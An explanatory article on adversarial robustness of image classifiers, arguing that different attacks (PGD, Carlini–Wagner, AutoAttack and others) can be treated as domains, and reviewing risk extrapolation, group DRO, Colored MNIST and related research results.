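# Adversarial robustness as domain generalisation: treating different attacks as different domains

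## Attacks, threat models and changes in the data

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes too faint to see can make these networks fail, and since 2017 they have had a training method that removes much of this weakness. But a network trained to resist one way of altering images often does badly against another. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) proposed a remedy from domain generalisation, the study of how a model can learn from several sources of data and still work on a new one.

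### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong although the correct answer has not changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. It added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the pictures. The two photographs look the same to a person. Each pixel value had changed by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

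Random noise of that size would have done almost nothing. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each of its *n* input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount ε, choosing each direction so that all the changes push the output the same way, the output shifts by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands. Random changes mostly cancel because they push the output in different directions. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

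### Threat models and size limits

A threat model is the set of alterations an attacker may make to each input. An attack is a procedure that searches for an adversarial example, usually within such a set. An attack that searches poorly can fail on an image even when the threat model allows an adversarial example for it.

The usual threat models limit the size of the alteration. Treat an image as a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the alteration δ as a list of the same length. Three measures of its size are common:

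- L-infinity is the largest change to any single number.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L1 is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs.

For small colour photographs, Ibrahim and colleagues used limits of 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 10 in L1. None of the three resulting sets of allowed changes contains another. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but gives an L2 norm of about 1.7 and an L1 norm of about 96, well above the other two limits. Changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the L2 and L1 limits but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit.

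Limiting the size of an attack's changes is meant to keep the correct answer the same, but it doesn't always do so. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that a strong attack had altered within the 8/255 limit. They estimated that the original label was no longer appropriate for roughly 10% of these images. Those images count against a classifier in the usual tests even though people get them wrong too.

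### How attacks search

The attacks that matter here are mostly white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model and all its parameters. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the model's loss (the number that training tries to make small) with respect to the image, and so learn in which direction each pixel should move to make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda, takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

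$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after *t* steps, *y* its correct label, θ the model's parameters, *L* the loss and α the step size. The symbol $\Pi_S$ stands for projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed point if a step takes it outside the allowed set. For an L-infinity limit, this means trimming each pixel value to within ε of its original value. A second trim keeps the values in the valid pixel range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The search usually starts from a random point in the allowed set. The formula is the L-infinity version. For L2, the usual step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

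An attack's tuning (settings such as its size limit, number of steps and step length) can matter a lot. Ibrahim and colleagues list their L2 test attack on colour photographs as 40 steps of length 2/255 with a limit of 0.5. Those steps add up to 0.31, so a search that starts at the original image can't reach the limit.

Five other attacks recur in this literature.

- Carlini–Wagner, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) in versions for three distance measures, looks for a small alteration that changes the answer by minimising the alteration's size together with a penalty that lasts until a wrong class wins.
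- DeepFool pretends that the classifier is linear near the image, steps to the closest boundary between classes under that pretence, and repeats until the label changes.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks (two self-tuning versions of PGD, a smallest-alteration search called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients) and counts a success by any of them.
- StAdv, the spatial attack, moves pixels by small distances so that the picture bends slightly.
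- RecolorAdv applies a single recolouring function to the whole picture, so that pixels of the same shade change in the same way.

StAdv and RecolorAdv fall outside the size limits above. Shifting a sharp edge by half a pixel can change some pixel values greatly while the picture looks unchanged.

### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Write *S* for the set of allowed alterations and *D* for the distribution from which images and labels come. Training should solve

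$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed alteration to an image that most increases the model's loss. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of choosing parameters that keep the loss low despite such alterations. Adversarial training alternates between the two. It runs an attack, normally PGD, on each batch of training images, then adjusts the parameters to classify the altered images correctly. It repeats the attack for each new batch because the model has changed and old adversarial examples may no longer cause errors. With the common choice of ten PGD steps, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

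The formula specifies a threat model but no particular attack. If the loss is small for every δ in *S*, no attack within *S* can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate it, and robustness to other attacks then depends on whether PGD comes close to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that it does. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the searches ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and that a network robust to PGD would withstand "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches".

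Their limited evidence was consistent with the conjecture. Their network for small colour photographs correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images, 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, and 46.8% under an attack that used Carlini and Wagner's loss within the same L-infinity limit.

### Robust accuracy, and where it stands in 2026

Most of the experiments use two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. The usual L-infinity limit is much larger on MNIST (0.3) than on CIFAR-10 (8/255), because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper and a person can read a digit through heavy grey noise.

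Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Ensemble accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every attack in a list:

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{A} \ell_{01}(\theta, A(x), y)\right]$$

where *A* runs over the attacks and $\ell_{01}$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 3 out of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Robust accuracy is 70% under the first and 60% under the second, but ensemble accuracy is 40%, since only four images survive both. Details vary a little between papers: *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also requires a correct answer on the unaltered image. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is already an ensemble accuracy over its four component attacks, which is one reason the field trusts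 it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers under AutoAttack with the 8/255 limit in L-infinity. An ordinary classifier scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' method reaches 44.04% under attack. The top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained on 300 million synthetic pictures and reaches 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. A variant called MeanSparse has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, but an attack adapted to its extra component lowers that to 73.10%.

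Most defended models score well below the best. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found an average of 53.44% over 98 CIFAR-10 models on this test, and an average loss of about 7.6 points on unaltered images compared with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reached 76.63% without adversarial training, using a classifier with random elements. That figure is not quite comparable with the others because it comes from a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from models of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human performance on attacked images.

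### Robustness that does not carry over

All of those scores are for attacks under one norm at one size. The table gives results from Ibrahim and colleagues for ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. Each column is a model trained differently, each row is a test, and each entry is the percentage of images classified correctly. The L-infinity attacks all use the 8/255 limit.

| Test | Ordinary training | Trained on L1 PGD | Trained on L2 PGD | Trained on L-infinity PGD |
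|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.6 | 92.1 | 87.1 | 77.4 |
| L1 PGD | 80.3 | 87.6 | 85.0 | 75.7 |
| L2 PGD | 19.9 | 47.8 | 70.9 | 66.6 |
| L-infinity PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 39.5 |
| L-infinity DeepFool | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 38.5 |
| L-infinity AutoAttack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 37.2 |
| L2 Carlini–Wagner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 11.2 |

The model trained on L2 PGD withstands that attack on 70.9% of images and L-infinity PGD on 9.7%. Much of this gap is unsurprising because the sets of alterations the two attacks allow overlap poorly. Researchers call the threat model used in training the source and the one the attacker uses the target. When the target includes alterations that the source excludes, the training formula gives no guarantee of robustness to them. The problem also affects larger networks and newer methods. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models built for the L-infinity limit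 and reports an average worst-case gap across norms of 23.5 percentage points.

The bottom row is more surprising because Carlini–Wagner here uses the same L2 norm as the training attack. Ibrahim and colleagues also tracked accuracy on held-out images while training a ResNet-18 on L2 PGD, and found that accuracy against L2 PGD could rise while accuracy against L2 Carlini–Wagner fell. They explain that the two attacks optimise different losses and so find different adversarial examples.

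The Carlini–Wagner attack in these experiments has no limit on the size of its changes, so it differs from PGD in its threat model as well as its search method. The missing limit may explain much of the drop from 70.9% to 1.3%, but it less clearly explains why one curve falls while the other rises. Ibrahim and colleagues defend including the attack, arguing that its changes tend to be harder to see than those of the bounded attacks.

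When the norm and limit both match, attacks agree more closely in L-infinity than in L2. The three L-infinity attacks in the table search in quite different ways, but their results are within about two points of each other in every column, much as Mądry and colleagues would have predicted. In a second experiment with better-tuned training, the model trained on L-infinity PGD scored 70.0% against L2 PGD and 57.7% against L2 AutoAttack, both with a limit of 0.5. The short steps of the L2 PGD attack are probably part of the reason for the gap.

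Training on a weak attack can do more damage than testing with one. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on the one-step FGSM at the full 8/255 limit learned to handle the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, but had no robustness to PGD within the same perturbation set. Changing only the search procedure can therefore undo robustness, although in these results changing the norm or size limit does so far more reliably.

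### Domains and domain generalisation

Machine learning has met a similar difficulty with no attacker involved. Suppose a network learns to find tumours in images from three hospitals, and then a fourth hospital starts using it. The tumours are the same, but the scanners, stains and patients differ, and accuracy may drop sharply. Each hospital is a domain, one of several related data distributions. The average loss of the model on one domain is its risk there:

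$$R_d(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_d}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

with $D_d$ the distribution of images and labels at hospital *d*.

The simplest way to train is to put all the images together and minimise the average loss. This is called pooled training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it ignores which hospital each image came from. With equal numbers of images from each hospital, the average loss is the average of the three risks. Risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 therefore count as no worse than risks of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, even though the first model does badly on one hospital's images and may have learned patterns that work only for the other two.

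Domain generalisation means learning from several domains to perform well on one not seen in training. Robey (2024) studied both this problem and adversarial examples in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, using Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals, as one test case. Methods in this field typically use domain labels, such as the hospital in Camelyon17, to look for a model whose performance is stable across domains. Training on pooled data discards these labels.

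Ibrahim and colleagues treat attacks, rather than hospitals, as the domains. CIFAR-10 images altered by L2 PGD form one domain, and those altered by Carlini–Wagner form another. Attacks used in training are seen attacks. Those held back for testing are unseen attacks, which correspond to the fourth hospital.

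## The argument for treating each attack as a domain

Ibrahim and colleagues presented their idea at a 2022 workshop on adversarial machine learning and revised the paper in 2023. They hoped methods designed for problems like the fourth hospital's would also help defend against attacks.

### The argument step by step

Let *P* be the distribution of images and their correct labels. An attack *A* takes an image *x*, its label *y* and the model's parameters θ, and returns an altered image *A*(*x*, *y*, θ). Altering every image in this way while keeping its label turns *P* into a new distribution, *P*(*A*, θ). The model's risk on this domain is

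$$R_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[L(\theta, A(x,y,\theta), y)\right]$$

The parameters θ appear in both the loss and the attack. An attack's images therefore change whenever the model does, unlike a hospital's images, which don't depend on the classifier.

Ibrahim and colleagues give three reasons to expect different attacks to produce different distributions. Two attacks can search different sets of alterations, as L2 and L-infinity PGD do, or optimise different losses, as PGD and Carlini–Wagner do. The same attack can also produce different images under different settings. For example, PGD with a limit of 12/255 can produce alterations that are impossible with a limit of 8/255.

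If two attacks on one model produced the same distribution, the model's risk would be the same on both. The network trained on L2 PGD did far better against that attack than against L-infinity PGD, so those two distributions must differ. Equal risk would not prove that the distributions were the same, since two attacks can fool a model equally often with quite different images.

Ibrahim and colleagues compare attacks to natural corruptions of images, such as blur, fog and noise. Attacks vary in family and tuning, much as corruptions vary in type and strength. An attack that was absent from training, or a familiar attack with stronger settings, is then an unseen domain.

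What should a defender aim for on all these domains? Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, define the goal of generalising to new domains as keeping the largest risk low, where the maximum runs over every domain that could arise and not only those in the training data. With attacks as the domains, the quantity to minimise is

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{all}}} R_A(\theta)$$

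This goal suits attacks better than it suits hospitals, because an attacker who can try several methods will use the one that works best, whereas people don't choose a hospital based on where the classifier fails. A model that is very robust to four attacks is still vulnerable if a fifth succeeds every time. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly note that adversaries may shift their attacks towards a model's weaknesses, so they want performance to be equal across attacks as well as good on average.

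The formula still lets the attacker choose only one attack for the whole dataset, while a real attacker can choose a different one for each image. Ensemble accuracy measures how well a model withstands this per-image choice, and equal risks across attacks don't determine it. If two attacks each fool a model on 30% of images, ensemble accuracy is 70% when they succeed on the same images and 40% when they succeed on entirely different ones.

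Some older defences fit the scheme, though they weren't designed for it. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on L1, L2 and L-infinity PGD together. One version minimised the average loss over the three attacks, which Ibrahim and colleagues point out is pooled training with three domains. Another trained on whichever attack gave the highest loss for each image, which they interpret as robust optimisation (training for the worst case) over the same domains. Neither version penalises differences in risk between attacks.

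The argument's main strength is that it doesn't require anyone to define the set of all harmless alterations. Mądry and colleagues' formula needs such a set *S*, and attacks like StAdv and RecolorAdv fall outside the usual choices of *S*. A defender who can't specify *S* can still collect several attacks and compare the model's performance across them.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, a dataset with no attacker in it, illustrates why equal performance on known attacks should help against unknown ones. Arjovsky and colleagues built it to show how pooled training can go wrong. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. Even a model that identifies every digit correctly can therefore predict the right label from the digit only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green. Red usually went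 with label 1 in the two training domains but with label 0 in the test domain.

The table shows how often two simple rules go wrong, computed from these probabilities.

| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Go by shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Pooled training selects the colour rule because its average error is 15%, compared with 25% for the shape rule. Training for the worse of the two training domains also favours the colour rule, whose error there is 20%, compared with 25% for the shape rule. The only warning sign is that the colour rule's error, unlike the shape rule's, differs between the training domains. Requiring equal risk across domains gives a reason to choose the shape rule, even though its error is higher in both training domains.

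Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain. V-REx, the form of risk extrapolation that penalises the variance of the risks, reached 71.5% on the training domains and 68.7% on the test domain. A network given only greyscale digits reached 73.0% on the test domain, so V-REx had removed most of the influence of colour.

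That success depended on good settings, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned on the test domain for some of their Colored MNIST results. They also ran the methods in DomainBed, a domain generalisation benchmark, choosing settings using only data from the training domains. There, pooled training scored 52.0% on Colored MNIST and V-REx 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%. A difference in risk between domains can help identify the right rule, but the training domains alone may not be enough to determine how heavily to penalise that difference. A defender preparing for unknown attacks also has no test domain to tune on.

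### Features that an attack can flip

For the comparison to carry over, image classifiers must depend on something that plays the part of colour. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they do. In their framework a feature is any function *f* that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

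$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse this tendency with allowed alterations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] < 0$$

Here inf means the lowest value the attacker can reach. Such a feature predicts the label on unaltered images but is misleading on attacked ones, much as colour in Colored MNIST predicts the label in the training domains but is misleading in the test domain.

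Ilyas and colleagues tested whether these features help with classification. They took a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and picked another class, say cat. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

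With the new classes picked at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. In a harder version, each original class always received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently suggested the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7%. It could only have learned this from the small alterations, which must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs.

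This is good evidence that features like colour exist in real images. It doesn't show that every adversarial example exploits one, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some don't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. These bugs don't involve a change in how a feature relates to the label, so training a model to ignore unstable features would not obviously remove them.

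Colour is also unusually easy to separate from shape, so *Invariant Risk Minimization* could colour the digits without changing their shapes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the larger ones that robust features respond to. A network can't simply drop such a feature and keep the rest, the way it can drop colour and keep shape.

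The argument also may not extend to new families of attacks. In Colored MNIST, all three domains differ in the same respect, the link between colour and label, and the test domain is a more extreme case of that difference. Raising the size limit of a known attack is a similar change, but a new family of attacks may flip a feature that no training attack touched. Suppose every training digit had a thick border for label 1 and a thin one for label 0, and the test domain reversed the borders. A classifier that used only the border would have zero error in both training domains, so comparing them would not reveal that it fails in the test domain.

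### Fixed labels and changing features

The comparison with Colored MNIST can hide a difficulty, which is that adversarial examples keep their correct labels by definition. If every possible image has one correct label, and attacks only change which images appear, then the distribution of images differs between domains but the probability of each label given the image does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

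In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the most likely label for the same image can change between domains. For example, a red 3 has a shape that suggests label 0 and a colour that suggests label 1. Given how the dataset is constructed, the probability that its label is 1 works out at 57% in the first training domain, 75% in the second and 4% in the test domain.

Some domain generalisation methods are useful only if the relation between image and label changes across domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, learns features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Under pure covariate shift, the whole image already meets this condition. Krueger and colleagues conclude that methods that promote only invariant prediction, including IRM, should not be expected to improve on pooled training in that case. If attacks cause only covariate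 shift, Colored MNIST seems to lose much of its appeal.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a shape *s* and a texture *t*, and has a label *y* that is +1 or −1. The shape always equals the label. The texture is 0.01 × *y* on unaltered images. An attacker, who may change each number by up to 0.02, changes the texture to −0.01 × *y*.

- Given the whole image, the relation has not changed. The correct label is the sign of *s* before and after the attack.
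- Given the texture alone, the relation has reversed. A texture of 0.01 means +1 on unaltered images and −1 on attacked ones.

Both descriptions are correct. For whole images, only the inputs shift, but for a learned feature, the link to the label changes. The attack can reverse this link because the PGD formula contains the label *y*, and each step moves the image away from that label. Random noise would blur the texture without systematically linking it to the wrong class.

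Real networks never use the whole image perfectly. They compress it into features, some of which may be much easier to learn than others. Suppose a network can identify the shape correctly on only 70% of images but identifies the texture without error. It trains on unaltered images and three attacks, only one of which can flip the texture. The texture rule has errors of 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%, an average of 25%. The shape rule has an error of 30% in all four cases. If the network can use only one of these rules, pooled training favours texture, while a strong enough penalty on unequal risks favours shape.

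If half the training images had been unaltered and half altered by the flipping attack, the texture rule would have averaged 50% accuracy, and pooled training would not have selected it either. So domain labels help mainly when a feature fails in a minority of the training domains and the robust alternative is hard to learn.

REx may have another advantage over IRM. Krueger and colleagues argue that penalising differences in risk can help even under pure covariate shift, because it makes a network with limited capacity use more of it on the inputs where it does badly. The case for REx therefore holds whether different attacks amount to pure covariate shift or change the links between features and labels, whereas the case for IRM depends on those links changing. Ibrahim and colleagues chose REx for more practical reasons, including that it is simple, fits any network architecture and can start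 from a model trained with an existing defence.

The assumption that attacks leave the correct label unchanged is only approximately true. Bartoldson and colleagues showed attacked images to people, and some of the images no longer fitted their original labels. For those images, the relation between image and correct label differs from the one in the training data, so a model that learns to give the original label learns the wrong answer.

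### Earlier work with two domains

Researchers had treated attacks as a change of domain before 2022, but they used only two domains, clean images and attacked images. They borrowed from domain adaptation, which, unlike domain generalisation, gives the learner some data from the domain where it will be used.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, wanted to make training on the cheap one-step FGSM hold up against stronger attacks. FGSM moves every pixel by the full allowed amount, so its examples lie at the edge of the allowed set and the network never sees the interior. Song and colleagues regarded these examples as a small and unrepresentative sample from the attacked domain. They trained the network to classify clean and attacked images correctly, and added two penalties on its logits, the scores for each class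 that it computes just before its final answer:

- One penalty made the averages and covariances of the logits similar for clean and attacked images. Covariances measure how the scores for different classes vary together.
- The other pulled each image's logits towards the centre of its own class and away from the centres of the other classes, using images from both domains.

Song and colleagues also had to prevent label leaking, in which a network trained on FGSM examples made with the correct label can learn to infer that label from the alteration. They did this by having their attack use the network's own prediction instead. Label leaking is an example of an attack changing the link between a feature and the label, in this case making the label easier to predict.

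On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 4/255, the penalties raised accuracy under PGD from 49.5% to 58.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86.2% to 84.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, accuracy under PGD rose from 7.4% to 68.6%. The results were more mixed when Song and colleagues added the penalties to training on PGD itself. Accuracy under PGD rose from 53.0% to 60.2% on CIFAR-10 but fell by a point on Fashion-MNIST, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, neither version trained properly. Every attack in these tests used the same L-infinity limit as training, so the tests covered new search procedures but not new threat models.

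Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, put the two-domain view on a more formal footing. Ibrahim, Irina Rish and Pouya Bashivan worked on both this paper and the 2022 one. It starts from a theorem in domain adaptation, which bounds the error on attacked images:

$$\text{error}_{\text{attacked}} \le \text{error}_{\text{clean}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + c$$

Here *d* measures how well a classifier can tell the features of attacked images from those of clean ones. It is zero if no classifier can tell them apart. The term *c* does not depend on the classifier applied to the features.

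The method then trains two networks against each other. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the features of clean images from those of attacked images in the same class. The main network learns to classify clean images and to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart. Bashivan and colleagues expected this to carry over to new attacks better than ordinary adversarial training, which lowers the loss only on the examples its attack finds.

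They trained on L-infinity PGD alone and tested with nine kinds of attack over a range of sizes. On CIFAR-10, the better version of their method beat both adversarial training and TRADES, a related method that penalises different outputs for clean and altered images, on every attack except AutoAttack. With the training limit of about 8/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 40.1% with adversarial training to 59.4% with their method. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 36.1% to 37.3%, while TRADES reached 43.5%.

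Since AutoAttack searches more thoroughly than PGD within the same limit, much of the apparent gain probably came from making adversarial examples harder for PGD to find. The bound doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the images that a given attack produces, and a stronger attack produces different ones.

Arjovsky and colleagues object more generally to matching feature distributions across domains, because the distribution of a good feature can differ between domains. If one hospital treats more patients with tumours than another, matching their feature distributions would hide that difference. The objection is weaker for attacks, because clean and attacked datasets contain the same images with the same labels, in the same proportions.

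Song et al. and Bashivan et al. train a network to treat an attacked image like a clean one, but they don't compare attacks with one another. Ibrahim et al. train for equal performance across several attacks, and use the differences between known attacks as a guide to unknown ones.

### What the argument predicts

Three predictions follow, and experiments can test each of them.

1. Equalising the risks on seen attacks improves accuracy on unseen ones. The right comparison is with a model trained on the same attacks without the penalty. An improvement confined to the seen attacks would count against the argument.
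2. Stronger tunings of seen attacks are easier to cover than new families. A larger limit or more steps should mostly push the same features further, like a stronger reversal of colour. A new family can flip features that stayed reliable throughout training.
3. Domain labels add something that pooling lacks. If pooled training on the same attacks does equally well with the same computing effort, then the variety of the attacks is doing the work and it makes no difference which attack produced which image. Ibrahim and colleagues took this possibility seriously, since earlier tests without an attacker had often found domain generalisation methods no better than pooled training.

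### What the argument assumes

1. Different attacks produce distinct distributions. Two names for nearly the same set of altered images would give the method nothing to compare. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about splitting one dataset at random, which produces two domains in name only. A difference in accuracy is enough to prove that two attacks differ for a given model, but not that they differ in a way that reveals unstable features.
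2. The domains are stable enough during training. Hospital images stay put, but *P*(*A*, θ) moves with every update of θ. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that moving data of this kind causes failures elsewhere in machine learning, notably in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. The procedure behind each attack does stay the same, so the differences between attacks may be steadier than the images themselves.
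3. The variation between seen attacks represents the variation still to come. Krueger and colleagues state this assumption openly for REx: shifts at test time may be larger than those in training, but should be of a similar kind. Their theorem for linear models requires three different interventions on every input variable. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 numbers that would mean more than 9,000 interventions, and Ibrahim and colleagues' models train on at most four domains, one of them unaltered images. The theorem also assumes interventions that set single variables to fixed values, which is not how attacks work. Any success with so few domains therefore has to come from experiment, since the theory doesn't guarantee it.
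4. The attacks are of comparable difficulty. REx can't tell a domain on which the model has learned too little from one on which nobody could do well. Krueger and colleagues found that it performed poorly when some domains were inherently noisier than others, and warn that it can force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere. Attacks range from small L1 changes that barely affect a model to Carlini–Wagner with no size limit at all. If the hardest attack in the training set is close to unbeatable, the easiest way to equalise the risks is to do worse on the rest.

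## Risk extrapolation: training for equal loss on every attack

Risk extrapolation (REx), the method Ibrahim and colleagues chose, extends an older method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Group DRO prepares a model for the worst of its training domains. REx also tries to prepare it for domains worse than any in training.

### The worst mixture of training domains

Group DRO assumes that the test data will be a mixture of the training domains in unknown proportions. If there are *m* domains with risks $R_1, \dots, R_m$, it minimises

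$$\max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i R_i(\theta), \qquad q_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the separate risks, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The worst mixture is therefore the worst domain on its own, and group DRO amounts to minimising the largest risk.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave a practical way to do this with neural networks. The algorithm keeps a weight for each domain. At each step it raises the weights of domains with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and trains the network on the weighted losses.

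They also found that group DRO stops helping once a network fits its training data perfectly. Every training loss is then close to zero, so the largest is about the same as the average. In one test, networks had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the hardest group was blond men. When the networks were trained to convergence, pooled training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% and pooled training 25.0%.

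Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, had already replaced domains with attack types in this formula, though they chose the worst attack separately for each image. They also added a term that pulls the weights towards equality, which gives a compromise between the average and worst losses, whereas REx extrapolates beyond the worst loss.

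### Extrapolating past the worst domain

Krueger and colleagues introduced two versions of REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Minimax REx (MM-REx) keeps the group DRO formula but lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit λ chosen in advance. The weights must still sum to one. The maximum then has a closed form:

$$(1 - m\lambda)\,\max_i R_i(\theta) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda < 0$$

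The worst of the *m* domains gets a weight of 1 − (*m* − 1)λ, and each of the others gets λ. With three domains and λ = −1, the weights are 3, −1 and −1, so lowering the risk on an easier domain raises the total. Setting λ to 0 gives group DRO, and setting it to 1/*m* gives the plain average. As λ goes to −∞, the formula forces the risks to be exactly equal.

Each domain can be represented as a point in a space whose coordinates are the probabilities of every possible pair of image and label. The mixtures of three domains fill the triangle between their points. Risk is linear in the probabilities, so it forms a flat surface over the triangle, usually tilted, with its highest point at a corner. MM-REx extrapolates by moving the corners outwards, and it minimises the highest risk over the larger triangle. If a model's risks on the three domains are very unequal, the surface is steep and the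 risk keeps rising outside the original triangle. Equal risks make the surface level, so the risk stays the same however far the corners move outwards.

This works exactly in Colored MNIST, where the test domain is 8 times the first training domain minus 7 times the second. The colour rule's error in the test domain is therefore 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%.

The picture describes attacks less well. The Colored MNIST domains contain the same kinds of coloured digit in different proportions, but L2 PGD and L-infinity PGD produce almost entirely different images. Subtracting one attack's distribution from the other's therefore gives some images a negative probability, and no real attack can produce such a distribution. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolated domains can have this defect. A new attack will also mostly produce images that no training attack produced, so its distribution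 lies off the surface.

Extrapolating from known attacks to new ones makes more sense for features than for whole images. Suppose a texture points to the wrong class on 5% of images under one attack and on 20% under another. For that texture, a new attack that raises the figure to 60% is an extrapolation of the first two. REx can help against new attacks to the extent that they extend the differences between training attacks in this way.

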